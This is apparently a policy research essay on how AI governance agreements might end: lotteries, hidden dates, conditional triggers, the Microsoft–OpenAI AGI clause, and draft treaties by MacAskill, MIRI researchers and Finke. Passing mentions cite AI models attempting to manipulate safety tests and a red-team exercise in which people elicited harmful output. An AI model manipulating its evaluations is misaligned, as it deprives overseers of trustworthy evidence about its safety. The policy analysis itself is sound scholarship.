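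In October 2025 the companies changed both the judge and the stakes. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The consequences of a declaration also became smaller:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Exclusive use of OpenAI's technology, and exclusive hosting of its developer interface | On AGI |
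| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Access to research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Use of models and products, including those built after AGI | After 2032 |

The 2030 backstop applied only to research methods, while the most valuable access, to models and products, no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which gave it an alternative if AGI was declared.

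A lot of money would still have depended on a declaration. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the revenue share at roughly 20%, or about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. It also noted that nobody outside the companies knew how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI chose to make, so it protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared too early, but not if OpenAI found it convenient never to declare.

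In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. On 27 April, the companies rewrote the contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft published the same terms.

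Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison, like The Verge, infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is hard to read the new terms any other way. The new terms set a different condition, under which the payments will stop before 2030 if they reach the cap. Both companies can add up the payments themselves, so they don't need a panel of experts to determine when that happens.

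Microsoft and OpenAI said that they wanted certainty and greater predictability. This counts somewhat against the idea that an uncertain end date helps partners cooperate, because the two companies had one and gave it up. But they needed it less than two governments in the restraint game would, because they have two safeguards that the governments lack. A court can enforce their contract up to its last day, and Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 deal, would lose money by harming OpenAI.

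### What the judges and the deadlines did

The four cases look different once one asks what would have happened if nobody had done anything:

| Arrangement | Who judged the condition | If nobody acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreement | The members, by agreeing on a replacement | The temporary rules continued | Permanent rules replaced them in 1973 |
| Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA | Restrictions expired on fixed dates | UN sanctions returned three weeks before the last UN date |
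| High Representative in Bosnia | The Steering Board | The office stayed open | It was still open at the end of 2025 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | OpenAI, later with an expert panel | The rights continued | The companies dropped the condition and the exclusivity |

Whoever gained from inaction could wait. The United States kept its Intelsat majority while the talks continued, and Iran needed only to hold out until October 2025. In Bosnia, anyone who valued the High Representative's protection could leave the property question unsettled. An exclusive AI arrangement would favour the member hosting the joint project if it continued until its members agreed that a condition had been met, or the member best prepared for an open race if it lapsed by default.

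Precise wording helped less than one might expect. The IAEA's test was far clearer than OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it depended on Iranian cooperation, which Iran could withdraw in a day. The Intelsat condition, an operational global system, was the easiest to observe, yet a calendar deadline triggered the committee's report. Vague terms were most harmful where whoever judged the condition had an interest in the answer. OpenAI could have declared AGI for its own benefit, and the Steering Board can always find some breach of Dayton. The IAEA gained nothing from finding Iran's programme peaceful, and neither side seems to have obtained a false finding from it.

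Deadlines worked best when they forced the parties to negotiate without ending the arrangement. Article IX got the Intelsat talks started within weeks of the planned date, and the satellites kept operating while diplomats argued. The Iranian deadline also forced a decision, but it removed the penalty at the same time, which left little room for further talks. In Bosnia the Council set closing dates and then abandoned them, so any new date would be less credible. A treaty could copy Intelsat by fixing a date for talks on a successor and keeping the restraints in force until the talks succeed. The weakness, which the Europeans faced in 1969, is that the member with the most votes has the least reason to finish the talks.

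Members of an agreement with a conditional end have to estimate both how likely the condition is to be met and how likely the other members are to rewrite it first. In February 2026, an outsider who trusted the companies' joint statement would have expected the AGI clause to stay, but it ended two months later. Two companies could settle the matter by trading exclusivity for fixed payments. The parties to the Iran deal spent more than a year from April 2021 trying to revive it and failed, though most said they wanted to. An AI agreement among many states would be at least as hard to amend, so its end condition would be more durable, whether or not it still made sense.

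## What AI treaty drafts say about their own end

Governments that wanted an AI agreement could start from several published drafts and outlines. Of the two most detailed, one is a temporary treaty with a deadline for replacing it, and the other has no time limit. No published draft appears to propose choosing the end date at random or keeping it secret.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the temporary treaty in January 2026 for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls it work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The treaty would create an exclusive arrangement, like the Multinational AGI Consortium, but it also specifies how long its first rules should last. Members would need the new body's permission for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations, and would accept oversight to verify that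 these runs did not produce an AI system that could automate much of AI research.

The members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. MacAskill defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee decides when a system meets this definition.

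The treaty text doesn't say who appoints the experts. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so it could probably choose the committee alone. It would have a reason to choose cautious experts, because a finding of AGI starts the countdown to rules that might reduce its share. The definition of AGI is also so strict that a committee could delay the finding for years by pointing to some task that people still do more cheaply.

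MacAskill's text also doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline. The original Intelsat's temporary rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. If MacAskill's temporary rules also stayed in force, the deadline would mostly be a target for the negotiations, and the United States could keep its majority by letting them drag on. If the rules lapsed, members would be free to race.

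Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment and might be able to pass one alone. Non-founding members, including companies, can buy 23% of the equity, but companies get no vote. If companies bought that entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States' 52% share would become 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding members, but the treaty text omits this requirement.

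MacAskill's security measures should make defection less rewarding. The project would encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founding members. Nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, so a host country that seized a data centre would not automatically get a working AGI. These measures would not stop a member from secretly training its own model.

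### Estimating the hazard

Suppose that the rules lapse if the members miss the deadline. The members don't know which year will be the last before AGI arrives, but once it does, they know that at most five years remain. With a lasting prize of 17 for the first defector, five years of restraint are worth 10 points and immediate defection is worth 20, so both members defect as soon as the committee announces its finding. The relevant hazard is therefore the yearly chance that AGI arrives, even though the treaty may run for another five years afterward.

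Forecasts from late 2026 give a rough idea of this hazard. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

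In early December 2026, the start of 2028 is about 1.07 years away. If p is the chance that AGI arrives by then and the hazard is constant, the chance that it arrives within one year is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/1.07). Hassabis gave no probability, so the table uses even odds within three years for his forecast. The last row is an assumption about MacAskill's stricter definition, not anyone's forecast.

| Basis | Chance of AGI within a year | Largest prize members could resist |
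|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, high end | 62% | 0.2 |
| Legg | 62% | 0.2 |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 33% | 3.1 |
| Hassabis, as even odds within three years | 21% | 6.7 |
| Stricter definition, as even odds within ten years | 7% | 27 |

Only the last row passes the earlier test, which requires a hazard of at most 10% to resist a prize of 17. At a hazard of 62%, restraint barely works even without a prize.

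MacAskill's definition of AGI requires AI to be cheaper than people, and "economically useful tasks" presumably include plumbing and nursing as well as office work. An AI system could outperform every scientist years before robots could do plumbing or nursing at a lower cost than people. The hazard under MacAskill's clause is therefore probably well below those in the first four rows, but nobody seems to have forecast AGI in exactly this sense.

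The treaty would also change the forecasts. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but an international monopoly might cause one. MacAskill, however, wants the international project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would accept earlier AGI in return for more control. The current figures are therefore a better guide to what governments might believe when they sign than to the odds afterwards.

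Governments may disagree about the hazard, and the one that expects AGI soonest may cause the agreement to fail. Suppose one member puts the hazard at 7% and the other at 33%. With a prize of 17, the second member defects. If the first member knows the second's estimate, it expects the defection and has no reason to restrain itself, even if it thinks AGI is distant.

How much 2045 matters also depends on these estimates. At a constant hazard of 7%, there is about a 29% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the start of 2045, in which case members would face a known last date. At 33%, the chance is below 0.1%. If AGI arrived in 2043, members would have about two years left instead of five.

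### When forecasters agree

Members can't see AGI coming as clearly as a date on a calendar, but they may come close if the experts agree. Take two groups of forecasters who both expect AGI around the middle of 2031. Each group's forecast follows a bell curve. The first group's has a standard deviation of four years, so AGI could easily come in 2027 or 2035. The second group's has a standard deviation of six months. If AGI has not arrived by the start of a given year, the chance that it arrives during that year is:

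| Year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide disagreement | 9% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| Close agreement | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 16% | 81% | 99% |

Without a prize, restraint requires at least a one-in-three chance that the treaty will continue. With close agreement, the chance falls below that in 2031. Members can see this in 2028 and reason backwards from 2031 almost as if the treaty named that year. With wide disagreement, the chance stays above one in three until the late 2040s, after the treaty's backstop date.

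Better forecasting could therefore weaken the agreement, although everyone has good reasons to want better forecasts. The forecasts in the hazard table, apart from the assumed last row, all point to roughly 2027 to 2029. MacAskill's project would probably narrow the range further, because once only one body is allowed to build frontier AI, the date of AGI depends mainly on that body's training schedule. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the project's board, who would presumably see the schedule.

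Forecasts can also change quickly. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, even its author with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All the update's authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial slowdown. Under a treaty like MacAskill's, the hazard members faced could have risen from tolerable to intolerable even if neither the text nor any member's behaviour had changed.

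Forecasts would matter much less if the members replaced the five-year limit with a yearly lottery that starts when AGI arrives, like the one suggested earlier for safety tests. With a one-in-ten chance of ending the agreement each year, restraint would hold against a prize of 17 even if AGI were certain to arrive next year. AGI might well increase the prize, so drafters would have to set the yearly chance of ending low enough for the larger prize.

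### A halt without a time limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI that greatly surpasses people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations for everyone, including its own technical body. It is a halt rather than an exclusive arrangement, though it might lead to an exclusive arrangement.

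The halt should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

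World leaders might also want to see progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

The conditions appear in the explanation of the plan, not in the articles on duration and amendment. Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council could end or relax it only by consensus. The Council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block lifting the halt. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years.

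This makes a sudden lawful end unlikely. The United States and China would know about any lawful end in advance because they would have to negotiate it, while other members would know less. Once the two countries were close to a deal, each would have reason to start preparing for higher limits. A series of reports on alignment research could give them reason to start years earlier.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets unusually harsh terms for leaving. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still face what the draft calls protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks and, as a last resort,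 military strikes.

These terms address a problem with notice periods, which is that a member that has given notice in the restraint game has nothing left to lose by cheating. Under these terms, it would lose the chips it needed for racing and would still face the threat of punishment after it left. A government that wanted to race would therefore have little reason to give notice, and might instead start a secret programme or openly refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, pointing out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

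They do not rule out shorter halts. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve alignment and the other problems. They prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt, which leaders can shorten if less time proves enough.

The agreement has an unlimited term, but better algorithms could make it ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in just over four years, and the draft requires neither approval nor monitoring for runs below 10^22. The draft therefore also bans research that would make such progress possible. If that ban failed, the agreement could lose its effect long before anyone lifted it.

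The October 2025 public statement on superintelligence sets a similar condition. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

A treaty would have to turn both requirements, public support and scientific consensus, into tests. Public support is easier to measure, because members could agree on a polling question and a required level of support. But everyone could then watch the polls approach that level, and companies or governments could pay for campaigns to move them. Scientific consensus changes more slowly. Since both conditions must hold, either one could delay the treaty's end.

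### Finke's seven conditions

Finke's paper more systematically compares ways to end an AI agreement. It assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to limit the computation used for training. It distinguishes conditions that relax the limit from those that end the agreement, and expects the limit to be raised gradually in a series of steps. None of the earlier treaties it surveys, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, contains a condition for when its purpose is achieved and the whole treaty ends.

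The paper grades seven types of condition on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition reflects whether the risks of AI have fallen, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition is met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty members keep and whether earlier treaties provide a successful precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

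| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
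| Members specify the condition later | – | – | High | Medium |

(The paper is inconsistent about the precedent for having no condition, which it calls low in the text but medium in its summary of the grades.)

A fixed time limit does badly on accuracy, partly because of the preparation before expiry discussed earlier. Finke adds that lobbyists could concentrate their efforts around the expiry date. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement with no end condition would normally last until all its members agreed to end it, so it could continue long after AI had become safe.

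The absence of incidents is easy to observe, but anyone who wanted the limits to stay could easily cause an incident. A quiet period would also provide little evidence about the safety of the more powerful systems that developers would build afterwards. A global AI project would let its members decide how much effort to spend on safety, but states might never create one. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

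Progress in preparedness rates highest for accuracy. Preparedness covers technical safety and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other shocks. The members might appoint an expert council to judge whether ending the agreement would substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. But governments could disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept, so they might prefer to ask it narrower questions, such as whether anyone can prove that a useful AI system meets its safety requirements.

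Even a narrow test can mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the organisers opened it to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. An AI agreement that ended on the basis of the first result would have ended too early.

Finke recommends combining a fixed term with a condition that members specify later. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

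This gives the members time to learn, but anyone who wants the agreement to end can refuse to accept any conditions. With a lasting prize of 17, a member that restrains itself in the fifth year gives up 18 points. If new conditions would extend the agreement by ten years on average, the extension is worth 20 points, so the member needs to see at least a 90% chance that the talks will succeed for restraint to be worthwhile. For a twenty-year extension, a 45% chance is enough. Without a prize, 5% is enough even for ten years.

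Members could also judge from the talks how likely success was. If the talks were going badly in year four, members could start to defect because they expected the agreement to expire. The optional extension would help only if members could count on it, and it would then create another known end date two years later.

Individual members could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would then need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

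Finke does not consider a lottery or a hidden date. By the paper's criteria, a pure lottery would probably do as badly on accuracy as a fixed time limit, since the draw does not depend on whether AI is safe. It would be easy to verify with a public randomness beacon but would have little precedent. A hidden date would have the same accuracy problem and would be harder to verify until it was revealed. A lottery that starts only after members meet a safety condition would be more accurate, though it would keep the limits in place for some time after they were no longer needed.

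This may explain why drafters have ignored random end dates. They mostly ask when it will be safe to stop restraining AI, whereas the game theory concerns how to keep members restrained until then. Finke's warning about preparation is one of the few passages that address both questions.

### The slowdown proposals of late 2026

Several companies and governments called for more control over AI in the autumn of 2026, and most of their proposals concern how to start slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two"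 before models reach critical levels of capability.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. A speed limit does not need an end date as a ban does, because development continues under it. But companies would still have reason to prepare if they knew the limit was about to rise.

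Some of Anthropic's own restraints do have an end. Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Rivals can plan around the delay's approximate end date. The release pause ends on a condition, but Anthropic judges whether its filters are good enough, and it earns money once it decides that they are.

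Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that rival states agree in advance on warning signs, which might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If the signs showed that dangerous capabilities were approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, the states would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

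Such a pause could last a long time if the same signs also decided when it ended, because a model that can manipulate tests does not lose that ability when training stops. The members would need another measure for ending the pause, such as better safeguards, and could then disagree about whether those safeguards were good enough. Starting and ending a pause may therefore require different judges as well as different tests.

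Governments were less specific. In September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns of serious risks from the rapid development of frontier models. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the declaration and the UN Secretary-General's call for "responsible pacing". That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

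Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. In a statement, he calls for every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself, but he gives no end date or condition for ending the halt. He also calls for licences that would require companies to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable, and this requirement could in principle become such a condition.

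The White House took a different course at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If companies are still pressing ahead, there is no period of restraint that an end date could undermine.

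## Costs to planning, consent and legitimacy

Any government that joined an agreement with an uncertain end would have to plan power lines, chip plants and budgets around a date it did not know. It would also have to explain the arrangement to its legislature and defend it to countries that had no part in it. A remedy that prevented late defection could still fail if governments refused to sign the agreement or later withdrew from it.

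### Decisions that take longer than the notice period

Electric power takes the longest to arrange. Connecting a new site to the grid can take four to ten years in many regions, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), although developers typically plan and build an AI data centre in two to three. A chip plant takes about 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, according to figures from the engineering firm Exyte in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Some developers avoid the grid by burning gas on site. But orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the International Energy Agency doubts that this route is any faster at scale (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

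These delays weaken the earlier case for a year's notice. A member with spare power could use the year to build a data centre, but a member without it would need a grid connection, which takes years, and would have to apply before it knew when the agreement would end. Under the one-in-five lottery, the agreement has a 59% chance of ending before a four-year connection is ready, and an 89% chance of ending before a ten-year one is.

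Members can gain by delaying an investment when they expect better information soon. Suppose a member can spend 10 points on power for a large AI site. The investment is worth 18 points if the agreement ends soon and 4 if it lasts, because the member can then only sell the power to other users. If the two cases are equally likely, investing now earns 1 point on average. But if a safety panel will settle the question in a year, the member can wait and invest only if the agreement will end soon, which earns 4 points on average before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay would reduce earnings in the good case by more than 6 points.

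Members are likely to put off decisions most under a conditional end date, because they keep receiving test results and panel reports that bear on when the agreement will end. They learn less by waiting under a lottery with constant odds, because the agreement's survival in one draw does not change its odds in the next.

The joint body has a different problem, because its own data centres may earn it nothing after the agreement ends. A data centre that costs 10 points and returns 2.5 a year recovers its cost in four years. In a fixed five-year term it earns 12.5. Under the one-in-five lottery it earns the same on average, but there is a 49% chance that the agreement ends before it recovers its cost. Members might therefore contribute less or demand a larger share of the returns. Researchers who moved abroad to join the body would probably want guaranteed severance pay.

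### What a yearly threat did to trade

Economists have measured this kind of uncertainty in trade between China and the United States. From 1980 China had temporary access to America's ordinary low tariffs, and in the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to revoke it. The House of Representatives voted to do so three times, but China never lost access. In 2000 the average tariff was 4% with this access and would have been 31% without it. The threat ended after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and the United States made the access permanent, though the tariffs actually charged hardly changed.

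Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this change to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of tariffs. They compared 3,211 narrowly defined industries, some of which would have faced much larger tariff increases than others if the threat had been carried out. Between 2000 and 2005, average export growth was 19 log points (about 21%) higher in the two-thirds of industries facing the largest potential increases than in the remaining third. The pattern held when they controlled for changes in tariffs, transport costs and other trade barriers, and for growth trends in each sector.

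Their other checks make a coincidence unlikely. The American threat did not predict the growth of China's exports to the European Union and Japan. It also did not predict American imports from Taiwan, which joined the WTO at about the same time but had never faced the yearly vote. The effect appeared only in industries where firms had to pay a sunk cost to start exporting. Those firms had a reason to wait, because they could not recover the cost if they later left the market.

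Handley and Limão then fitted a model to estimate the total effect. They estimated that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38%, which was over one-third of the growth in those exports during the period. The uncertainty had harmed American consumers as much as a permanent tariff of 13 percentage points would have. Chinese goods were a small share of spending, however, and the estimated rise in overall manufacturing prices was only about 0.5%.

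The model also implies that exporters saw a 13% chance each year of losing the status. Nobody could observe that belief directly, and *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) estimates the chance at only about 3.2%. In its monthly data, trade rose before each year's decision and fell once the status was safe. The swings were 62% as large as the possible tariff change, so a threatened increase of 30% would correspond to a swing of about 19%.

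If a lottery to end the agreement has only one draw a year, members might stockpile chips every autumn and slow their purchases every January. Drafters could spread the risk by holding a monthly draw with a 1.8% chance of ending the agreement, which gives about the same 20% chance over a year.

The size of the trade effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Chinese exporters feared a single bad outcome, whereas some members of an AI agreement would gain from its end. Part of the export growth also came from a fall in the average tariff firms could expect, but a lottery with the same average length as a fixed term leaves the average unchanged. Still, Handley and Limão attribute 71% of the export effect to risk alone, and the mechanism does apply to AI, because chip plants and power lines are very large sunk costs.

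Waiting can sometimes be useful, because the uncertainty that held back Chinese exporters could also hold back permitted preparation, which is what the drafters want. But it would discourage members from building data centres for hospitals or paying into the joint body too.

### Who can afford to be ready

A rich member can prepare for an uncertain end more easily than a poor one. Suppose each year of staying ready reduces a member's payoff by 2 points, and being ready on the last day adds 30 points for a member with a large AI industry and 5 for a member with a small one. If the end date is known, both prepare in the final year. If a lottery instead gives the agreement a one-in-five chance of ending each year, a year's readiness adds an average of 6 points for the member with the large industry, so it always stays ready, but only 1 point for the other, so it never prepares.

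The lottery therefore stops only the member that worries the others least from preparing. When the agreement ends, the gap between that member and the one that kept preparing is wider than it would have been under a fixed date. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, so a member that hosts them could keep a lot of capacity in reserve. Other members might accept a lottery only if the joint body paid for some of their preparation or guaranteed them computing power for a few years after the agreement ends.

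### What a legislature would approve

A legislature that approves a fixed term knows how long it is committing the country for. With a lottery, it approves a set of odds, which it can debate and ask officials to explain. The one-in-five lottery, for example, has a 41% chance of outlasting a four-year presidential term. With a conditional end date, it approves a test and a panel to apply it, and the length of the commitment depends on how future panellists interpret the test.

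A hidden end date requires more trust, because legislators would have to approve a commitment without knowing how long it lasts. Telling them the date would remove this objection, but it would also remove most of the secrecy. If each person who knows the date independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% when five people know it and about 63% when 100 legislators do.

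International law also discourages secret terms. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty with the UN Secretariat, which then publishes it. No party may invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, such as the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations* traces the rule to the ideal of diplomacy without secret pacts, which President Woodrow Wilson advocated in 1918.

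A secret treaty is still valid, however. Azaria's *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* cites a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain in which the International Court of Justice held that failure to register an agreement does not affect its validity. An injured member could respond to a breach by suspending some of its own obligations. It could also go to a court outside the UN system, though a public hearing might reveal the treaty.

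How Article 102 would apply to a hidden date probably depends on who sets the date. If the members agree on 31 December 2034 in a side letter, the letter is part of their agreement, and registering it would make the date public. If the registered treaty instead requires a keeper to draw a date by a stated method and seal it, the members have arguably registered everything they agreed to, since none of them knows the date. This second design, which is close to a lottery, looks legally safer.

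A legislature could not rely on international law to release the country from a secret commitment. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980), a state can disown consent given in violation of its domestic law only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. Azaria describes this as a high threshold. In a 2002 case, Nigeria could not rely on a constitutional limit on its head of state's power to sign, although the limit was public in Nigeria. A president who accepted a sealed date without the legislature's required approval might therefore still bind the country.

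### When members regret the result

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty may end in conformity with its own provisions, or at any time by consent of all the parties. The first rule allows lotteries, conditions and sealed dates. The second means that members cannot bind themselves to a result they all dislike. They can end the agreement by consent if a draw extends it against everyone's wishes, or sign it again immediately after a draw ends it.

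A draw is harder to handle when most members regret the result but one welcomes it. Suppose a draw ends a nine-member agreement after a year, but eight members want to continue. If the ninth has the most advanced AI industry, the others may have to offer it better terms to bring it back. Now suppose the draw continues the agreement and only the leading member wants it to end. That member has no legal right to leave, but it may be too strong for the others to stop. A strong member can therefore take advantage of a draw that ends the agreement, and may be able to ignore a draw that continues it.

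Expecting to renew the agreement can make members less likely to defect. If they renew half the time after a draw ends the agreement, and never after a breach, the one-in-five lottery has an effective hazard of 10%, and the largest prize for defecting that members could resist rises from 7 to 17. But renewal depends on politics, which governments can partly foresee. If everyone expects a hostile president to take office in 2031 and refuse to renew, the odds of renewal are no longer constant, and members may start to defect before then.

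No arms treaty seems to have ended by lot, so it is unclear whether governments would respect an unwelcome draw. The Iran nuclear deal is a discouraging precedent, because Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of UN sanctions in 2025 even though the procedure for restoring them was a decade old. A public draw would be much harder to dispute than a finding that Iran had broken its promises, but a government might still refuse to comply if a decisive lead were at stake.

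### Leaving without waiting for the end

A right to withdraw adds another way for the agreement to end. Suppose each member has a 5% chance a year of leaving for domestic reasons, and one departure ends the agreement. Added to the one-in-five lottery, this raises the total yearly chance of an end from 20% to 28% with two members, and to 50% with nine, the number of founders in Forethought's draft. In the restraint game, the largest prize that members could resist falls from 7 to about 4 when that chance is 28%, and to about 1 when it is 50%.

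Withdrawal undermines each remedy differently. When one member gives notice, that creates the known last day that a lottery was meant to avoid. A member that has stolen a hidden date can leave shortly before it, and an unexplained departure would make the others suspect that the end was near. Under a conditional end, a member can leave just before a finding that it dislikes. Withdrawal undermines a short fixed term least, because a dissatisfied member can often wait for the term to end.

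The members could leave out a withdrawal clause. If a treaty provides for neither termination nor withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a member leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the member must give at least 12 months' notice. A treaty that ends by lottery provides for termination, so Article 56 would not seem to apply. Members who wanted to leave would then have to wait for the draw or get everyone's consent, unless another rule released them.

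Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely example would be an outside country gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But this would not qualify if the treaty mentions such outsiders, because the members plainly foresaw them. An unlucky draw would not qualify either, since the members knew the odds when they signed.

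Under Article 65, a member that invokes such a change must normally give the others at least three months to object. If any of them objects, the dispute goes to negotiation or another peaceful procedure. That is slow compared with a secret training run, so a government that feared an outsider might leave before the dispute was settled.

### Power over the end, and countries without a vote

If the end date is hidden, whoever keeps it holds information every member would want, and leaks would favour the member with the best spies. If the end is conditional, whoever judges the condition can decide when the whole world may resume AI development. Finke counts disagreements between an expert council and governments as a loss of sovereignty. A public lottery gives nobody this kind of power, but it can end the restraints while AI is still dangerous, and voters may find it hard to accept that chance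 decided the matter.

A temporary monopoly may also become permanent. Suppose that after eight years the joint body has grown too powerful for its members to close. A fixed five-year term would end before then, while the one-in-five lottery has a 17% chance of lasting longer. A conditional end date doesn't guarantee that the body will close in time, and Bosnia's international overseer stayed open many years past its planned closing date. Renewal can have the same result, as with China's "temporary" trade status, which lasted two decades and then became permanent. If the body builds superintelligence early, whoever controls the system may be able to ignore any end date.

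Countries outside the project have the weakest position. Forethought admits that its choice of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Outside countries that agree not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

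They would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them less than 0.03%. Countries that refused to stop training would lose access to AI-related trade. So a country that accepted the bargain without buying a larger stake would restrain itself like a member but have little or no say in when the restraint ended, and it would be the last to learn a hidden end date.

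| | Fixed, renewable date | Random end | Hidden end | Conditional end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
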